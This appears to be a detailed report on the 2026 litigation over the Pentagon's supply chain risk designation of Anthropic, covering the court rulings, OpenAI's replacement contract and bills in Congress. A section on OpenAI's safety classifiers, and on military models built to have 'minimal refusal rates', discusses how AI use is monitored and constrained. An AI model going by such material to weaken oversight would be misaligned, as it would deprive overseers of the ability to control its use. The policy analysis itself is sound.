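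Congress's choice of "any person" in 2018, when it could have repeated "an adversary", supports the majority's reading of the statute. But under that reading, the definition would cover almost all suppliers of restricted software. For example, a company whose accounting program locks users out when their license expires has also designed its product to deny use.

The main protection for such companies is that the secretary must find the exclusion necessary and rule out less intrusive measures. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued at the May hearing that the Pentagon had an easy alternative, which was not to buy Claude. The majority rejected Anthropic's challenge and let Hegseth's finding stand. One argument in Hegseth's favor is that not buying Claude directly would have left it in the software of Palantir and other contractors, whereas section 4713 covers subcontracts.

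The two courts also differed in how far they trusted the Pentagon's judgment. CCIA reported that the majority gave it "more deference" because the case involved national security. Clearinghouse quotes the majority as holding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because balancing the risks of a new technology was part of his responsibility. Lin accepted that courts owe the Pentagon deference on such questions, but wrote that even maximum deference would not justify the section 3252 designation, since nobody had given a concrete reason to expect sabotage.

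### Henderson's dissent

Henderson's dissent deals only with the definition of supply chain risk. She argued from the statute's wording and legislative history that Congress wanted to stop "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had put its restrictions in a contract and defended them in public, so it had deceived nobody. Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition, which reverses her position, probably because a "not" is missing.

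Henderson also objected to the consequences of the majority's "sterilized definition", as CCIA quotes her. Under that definition, she wrote, a contractor able and willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Congress would hardly have used the word "risk" for something a supplier promises in writing to do.

The dissent is weakest when a supplier makes its threat openly. A supplier that announced it would switch off targeting software during any war it disapproved of would deceive nobody, but it would pose a serious danger. On Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could not use section 4713 against that supplier and would have to rely on its ordinary power to buy from someone else. That should usually be enough, because the Pentagon would know about the condition in advance.

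### Punished for speech, or excluded for a refusal?

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its opinions, but it does not require the Pentagon to buy a product on terms it dislikes. The free speech claim therefore depended on whether Hegseth would have done the same to a company that refused his terms without speaking publicly about the dispute.

Lin required Anthropic to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If Anthropic showed this, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech, but Lin disagreed because Anthropic had been discussing how far the government should be able to use advanced AI,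 which is a matter of public concern even when it comes up in a contract.

She relied mainly on the officials' words to judge their motive. Hegseth's February 27 post attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". These remarks are strong evidence that Amodei's public criticism influenced them, because a hidden flaw in Claude would be equally dangerous if he had never given an interview.

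The government argued that it would have made the same decision even if Anthropic had said nothing in public. Lin rejected this for two reasons. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials had granted Anthropic a security clearance and praised Claude. Government lawyers had also told her that the Pentagon feared secret changes to the model regardless of what its contract allowed. She took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared Anthropic the designation.

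Her second reason is weaker. Hegseth had told Amodei on February 24 that acceptance would avoid the designation, and a theory that lawyers developed months later is poor evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February. It does suggest that the government's account of the danger was not what had motivated him.

The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that it "deemed essential", and contrasted this refusal with Anthropic's "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". Lin had focused instead on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand. A court could find that nobody had punished Amodei for wanting AI laws without settling whether somebody had punished him for criticizing Hegseth. Anthropic's later petition indicates that the majority also found no evidence of retaliation, according to Bot Mutiny's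 *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The courts also judged different acts. Lin considered Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation together. The first two went far beyond a contract dispute, because Trump had shut Anthropic out of agencies with no military role and Hegseth had told contractors to stop all business with it. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is much closer to an ordinary decision not to buy from a company.

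When the government acts as an employer or customer, courts often weigh its practical needs against the speaker's rights, an approach named after the Supreme Court's decision in Pickering v. Board of Education (1968). Lin thought the approach did not apply, because the government had tried to influence other companies by making a public example of Anthropic, and that Anthropic would win even if it did apply. At the July hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

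The government probably would not have excluded Anthropic if the company had accepted the disputed contract term. Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic two days before Amodei publicly refused, and he offered to drop the threat if the company gave in. But newspapers were already covering the dispute, and the refusal does not explain the insults, the wider bans or the complaints about the press in Michael's memorandum. The D.C. Circuit's explanation is plausible for the exclusion alone, but it would be much less plausible for everything the government did that week.

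### Was notice after the decision enough?

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to warn a company and let it respond before taking away its right to compete for government work. Anthropic knew the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice first. Notice would have let Anthropic correct Michael's mistaken belief that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation. She also saw no emergency, since the Pentagon decides when to install new versions of Claude.

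The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had acted fairly because it "promptly notified" Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and let the company contest them. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic complains in its petition that Hegseth invoked the statute's exception for urgent cases in "a single conclusory sentence" and that the majority excused any violation as harmless.

The Pentagon's decision in June to reaffirm the designation somewhat supports the view that earlier notice would have changed nothing. But officials defending a decision in court have a strong reason not to reverse it. They might have been more open to correction before Hegseth publicly announced his conclusion.

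The majority's ruling on notice is also hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's August 18 decision about Hesai, a technology company that the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". The court held that the Pentagon should have told Hesai about the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the label became final, unless there was a particular need for speed. It refused to presume that a response would have made no difference. Lin relied heavily on the Hesai decision nine days later.

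Winning on this point alone might not help Anthropic much. In Hesai's case, the court found only procedural errors, so it sent the matter back to the Pentagon and left the designation in place.

### Can both rulings stand?

The two rulings can both stand because each court reviewed a separate designation under a different statutory definition, so Anthropic can be a supply chain risk under one law and not the other. The overlap still puzzled lawyers. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, an April post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reprinted the order refusing to suspend the designation but left open how it interacted with Lin's injunction.

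The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. The First and Fifth Amendments are the same whichever procurement law an official uses, and Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, based on the same memorandum. The D.C. Circuit had a narrower set of acts before it, which explains part of the courts' disagreement about speech but less of their disagreement about notice, since Anthropic had no chance to respond before either designation. Neither court has to follow the other, and appeals from the California court go to the Ninth Circuit.

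Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. Contractors may use Claude in work for other customers, and Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider bans that Trump and Hegseth announced.

Neither court decided whether Anthropic's limits are wise. Lin did not need to, because the government may not punish a company even for a foolish opinion, and she accepted that the Pentagon could choose a supplier without such limits. The D.C. Circuit majority left it to Hegseth to weigh the risks. A judge could therefore have upheld or struck down the designation whether or not they agreed with the limits.

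### What other contractors fear

Trade associations told the California court that the government's measures had led to "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Their members had built Claude into products for the government and did not know which ones they would have to redesign. Four technology associations, including CCIA, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington (Industry Trade Associations, 2026).

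After the September ruling, CCIA warned that the majority had turned a defense against foreign spying into "a potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". Software suppliers routinely limit how customers may use their products, and many can enforce those limits technically. Under the majority's reading, if the Pentagon decides such a limit is unreasonable, it could threaten the supplier with exclusion rather than just the loss of one contract.

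CCIA has an interest in the outcome, and its warning may overstate the legal change. The majority relied partly on the difficulty of predicting what an AI model will do, which is less of a problem with an accounting program. A secretary of defense would also have to put a national security finding in writing each time. But even if the Pentagon rarely uses the power, a small supplier that has seen what happened to Anthropic may accept a term it would otherwise have refused, and nobody outside the negotiations would know.

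### The petition for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The full court rarely grants such requests, and when it does, it is usually to settle a very important question or to keep its own decisions consistent. Anthropic argues that its case qualifies on both grounds and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

The petition makes four main arguments, according to Bot Mutiny:

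- **The definition.** Without a requirement of hostility or bad motive, the secretary has "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors.
- **The statutory procedure.** Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required without properly explaining the urgency.
- **Due process.** The ruling gives an American company "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations", which under the D.C. Circuit's earlier decisions usually receive notice before the government designates them.
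- **Free speech.** The majority overlooked Hegseth's own attacks on Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology, although Lin had found direct evidence of retaliation in the parallel case.

Anthropic warned more broadly in its petition that if the ruling stands, companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The due process argument may be the best reason for the full court to step in, because the apparent conflict is with the D.C. Circuit's own decisions. The argument about the definition matters more to Anthropic. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, the Pentagon would need evidence that Anthropic might act deceptively or with hostile intent, and could not fix the designation just by repeating the procedure with proper notice.

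Morse thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the court is willing to overrule its own panels in disputes of this kind.

The petition was still undecided when Morse wrote on November 20. The Associated Press expected the government to fight Lin's August ruling in California, but it is unclear whether the government has appealed.

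## What did the Pentagon and other AI companies do afterwards?

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models and had reportedly stopped using Claude by October 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed an agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's announcement on February 27. The agreement's published terms resemble Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, but the weapons clause adds little to the Pentagon's own rules. Congress began work on a law covering both uses but had not passed it by mid-November.

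### OpenAI's weapons clause

The Intercept (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the Pentagon "agrees with these principles, reflects them in law and policy", and that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon contained them. This surprised people because Anthropic had just lost its Pentagon business over what looked like the same principles. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* called it "perplexing".

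OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. It also quotes the contract, whose limits are narrower. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", essentially the phrase Anthropic had refused. The models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

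The effect of OpenAI's clause depends almost entirely on that last condition. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each attack. If the Pentagon's reviewers approved a swarm that selects and attacks people without human supervision, OpenAI's clause would probably permit its model to direct the swarm. Anthropic's limit would forbid Claude from doing so even with the reviewers' approval.

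OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the terms. The published terms on testing support this, because they cite the directive by its date, January 25, 2023. But the condition about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date, so the Pentagon could argue that it means whatever policy is current. Trump ordered the department to rewrite the directive in June, which made the question a practical one.

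OpenAI also relies on delivering its models only through the cloud and not installing them on "edge devices", such as a computer inside a drone. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. A drone would need one to keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio, but while the radio link works, a model in a data center could choose targets for a thousand drones and send them orders.

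### The surveillance clause and its amendment

The first version of the surveillance terms, from February, was weak. It barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" and tied this limit to existing laws such as the Fourth Amendment and FISA. The government reads those laws as letting agencies buy Americans' records without a warrant, so the clause did not rule out the practice that worried Amodei most. *All Lawful Use* found nothing in the contract to prevent such purchases, a criticism that fits the February text better than the amended one.

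On March 2 OpenAI published two more sentences. In them, the Pentagon agreed not to "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and accepted that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. That should also apply to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has bought Americans' location data.

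The amendment forbids a use of purchased data that the government considers legal. In one respect it is stricter than Anthropic's limit, because it omits the word "mass" and so seems to protect a single suspect. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken it. If the Pentagon bought a dataset to look for foreign spies and the model read the records of a million Americans along the way, the department could say that it never set out to monitor those Americans.

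According to press reports, Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon broke down on February 27 because the Pentagon wanted Claude to analyze data collected in bulk from Americans. Three days later, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a written restriction on much the same subject. Perhaps the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the amendment made the restriction acceptable, or perhaps the Pentagon wanted to show that Anthropic had been unreasonable. Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked Hegseth whether he offered other companies narrower language that he did not offer Anthropic.

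| | Anthropic's two limits | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised swarm that has passed the Pentagon's review | Forbid it | Probably allow it, though OpenAI says cloud delivery rules it out |
| Bulk profiling of Americans from purchased data | Forbid it | Forbid it since March 2, if it is deliberate |
| Tracking one American suspected of spying | Allow it | Seem to forbid it since March 2 |
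| High-stakes automated decisions about people | Do not cover them | Forbid them where existing rules require a human to approve |
| Company's means of detecting a violation | None on classified networks | Filters it runs itself, and staff with clearances |

OpenAI's terms are therefore clearly weaker than Anthropic's on weapons. On surveillance, the amended terms come close to Anthropic's limit and may be stricter in places, depending on how the Pentagon reads "deliberate".

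### Who watches the model?

OpenAI argues that its red lines are easier to enforce than Anthropic's. It keeps control of its "safety stack", the checks that surround the model, and it can update its classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI says these arrangements let it verify for itself that nobody crosses the lines, and that it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. It contrasts its approach with that of other labs, which it says relied mainly on usage policies. That is a roughly fair description of Anthropic's position, because Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov.

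But these safeguards undermine the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael had justified the designation partly by the danger that a supplier might alter a model during an operation. On the day Hegseth announced the designation, the department signed with OpenAI, which says it can change the filters on a running system. If OpenAI describes the arrangement accurately, it has more of the power the Pentagon feared than Anthropic ever had. If the Pentagon replies that it trusts OpenAI not to misuse that power, then its objection to Anthropic was about trust and had little to do with the technology. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated, and asked it to offer every lab the same terms.

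Accounts differ on how often OpenAI's military models refuse requests. A contract document that the Pentagon released under the Freedom of Information Act describes "OpenAI Mission Models" built for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that both sides signed a separate document on February 6, which shows that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of the contract with the same contract number. OpenAI says the first document was a draft and that the department removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it.

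The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this document was the signed contract. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said the document was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The February 27 agreement has a section under the same heading, but the Pentagon blacked out all of its text. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its framing calls for some care, though the documents came from the government.

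The phrase may be innocuous. Anthropic also trained Claude Gov to refuse less than the commercial version, because an analyst who studies bombings needs a model that will discuss bombs. But when a model refuses fewer requests, its red lines depend more on the contract and on whoever reads the classifiers' warnings.

### The leaked post and the employees

The internal post in which Amodei attacked the OpenAI deal and used the phrase "straight up lies" leaked to the press on March 4. The next day he apologized for its tone. He said he had written it within hours of Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the news of OpenAI's agreement, and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He denied that Anthropic had leaked it.

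He did not retract the substance of the post, and he said in the same apology that even OpenAI had later called its announcement confusing. But he called the post an "out-of-date assessment", which was true at least of surveillance, since OpenAI had amended its terms two days before the leak.

Scientific American reported that OpenAI hastily added the surveillance guardrails after Altman faced a large backlash from the public and the company's own staff. OpenAI says it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible. Both accounts can be true, and amending the contract three days after signing it suggests haste. On March 6, protesters against the contract displayed mock killer robots near the Capitol in Washington.

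Thirty-eight employees of other AI companies supported Anthropic in court, even though their employers had much to gain from its exclusion. Those employers still signed agreements with the Pentagon.

### What Google and xAI accepted

Much less is public about the other suppliers. In February, days before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic, xAI agreed to put its model Grok on classified systems. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. In a July letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) complained that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the terms except that they allow "lawful operational use". She noted that Reflection had not yet released a model to the public.

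The contracts that The Intercept published in September do not show what limits apply to Google's and xAI's classified work. They include the agreements the two companies signed in July 2025 to build prototypes, but Biddle was still waiting for the papers on the classified work. Google and xAI may have obtained restrictions like OpenAI's, or the law and the Pentagon's own policies may be the only limits on their models. OpenAI's statement that several other labs "generally" share its red lines does not settle this, because a company can hold a principle without writing it into a contract.

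A clause in the 2025 contracts required the companies to provide "risk forecasting", predicting the dangers of their own future models so that the Pentagon could avoid surprises. The stated reason was that the labs have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". Amodei's warning that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons is close to this service. But the Pentagon had not promised to follow such advice, and a supplier that gives advice does not usually make following it a condition of sale.

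Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, doubts that the labs are good at such forecasts. She also objects to letting any company decide how far to constrain a state's military, which she considers the state's obligation. That objection applies to both OpenAI's filters and Anthropic's limits.

Warren also cited press reports that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objection to "any lawful use". Anthropic had not done so by late November, when it was still fighting the designation in court.

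### Taking Claude off the networks

Removing Claude took longer than the Pentagon had planned. Some contractors began cutting ties with Anthropic at once, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), and the department's own components had 180 days from early March to stop using Claude. But the war with Iran had just begun, and the Maven targeting platform used Claude. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, citing The Washington Post, described the model as still a key part of the campaign after the ban. Amodei promised to keep supplying Claude at a nominal price, with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed.

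In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove every Anthropic product by September 1, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's products and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) quotes him as saying that Maven had switched "months ago".

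The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. 정 (2026) summarized the report for Korean readers in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, writing that the department had meant to finish by the end of August but ran late because so many systems contained Claude. The BBC's account of Maven is hard to reconcile with Michael's, and Michael had reason to make the platform's move to other models sound quick and easy. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carried the BBC story in Spanish, presents that move as recent.

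He also said it had improved the tools, and that service members who use Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael owned stock in xAI and offered no test results. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. That is weak evidence about the models, because the official mainly blamed the Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email.

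Michael made a better point when he said that, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, relying on a single model was a mistake because any supplier can fall behind.

Anthropic's two limits no longer restrict anything on the Pentagon's networks, because they applied only to Claude, which is no longer on them. A supplier's refusal can keep a capability from the military only while nobody else sells it, and the Pentagon had a replacement under contract the same day. At most, Anthropic delayed any forbidden use by the months it took to move the work.

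It is still unknown whether the Pentagon wanted either use that Anthropic prohibited. No public evidence shows that it has given a replacement model control of a fully autonomous weapon or used one to profile Americans in bulk. If it never does either, the military's only loss from the limits will be a supplier it had praised, which the Pentagon chose to give up.

Anthropic had just made autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance a public issue, which probably led OpenAI to publish its contract terms and to amend them within three days.

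### Bills in Congress

Lawmakers took up autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance soon after the designation. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reports that by March 11, Senate Democrats had settled on the annual defense authorization act, which Congress nearly always passes, as the best place for limits on military AI. An early House amendment failed in committee. Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* quotes the objection that "we haven't even figured out what to do on artificial intelligence as a body".

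Feiner reported that Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, set out to "codify" Anthropic's red lines, and that Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced a bill against the Pentagon's use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The version that advanced came from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted it into the committee's draft of the defense bill, completed on June 10. The draft also included parts of a bill by Mark Kelly of Arizona that aimed to ensure "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

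The Senate draft would turn the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add specific duties. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses, and nobody could use AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

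The draft is stricter than Anthropic's limit in one respect, since Anthropic's limit does not clearly rule out a weapon that nobody can call back. But its standard of "appropriate" judgment is looser, because it still lets the Pentagon decide how much judgment is enough. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the draft also does not directly address the existing power to waive the directive's reviews. The Pentagon office that would oversee the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

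On surveillance, the draft would stop the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Read literally, this goes further than Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance of Americans, because it would also protect a single suspect or a foreign visitor. A ban that broad would obstruct ordinary counterintelligence, so its value depends on its exceptions. The Arms Control Association found the draft's protections less specific than those in the rival Democratic bills.

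The House version requires less. Basumallik and colleagues report that it would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and include procedures for identifying the commander responsible for each use of force. The Pentagon would decide most of the policy's content.

Some experts doubt that even the Senate's wording would keep people in control. One of them told Oyer (2026) that without ways to hold someone accountable, the provision might preserve "the appearance of human control while the substance of it continues to erode". An officer might approve whatever the software proposes, a danger critics also see in Anthropic's limit.

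An earlier defense act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. The models that replaced Claude were in use on classified networks before that standard was due.

None of the new provisions is law. Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill on July 14 to protest the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On November 12, Democrats were still trying to remove an unrelated measure on military technology shared with Israel (Ioanes, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, 2026). The bill lapses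 if the two chambers do not agree on a text before the new Congress meets in January.
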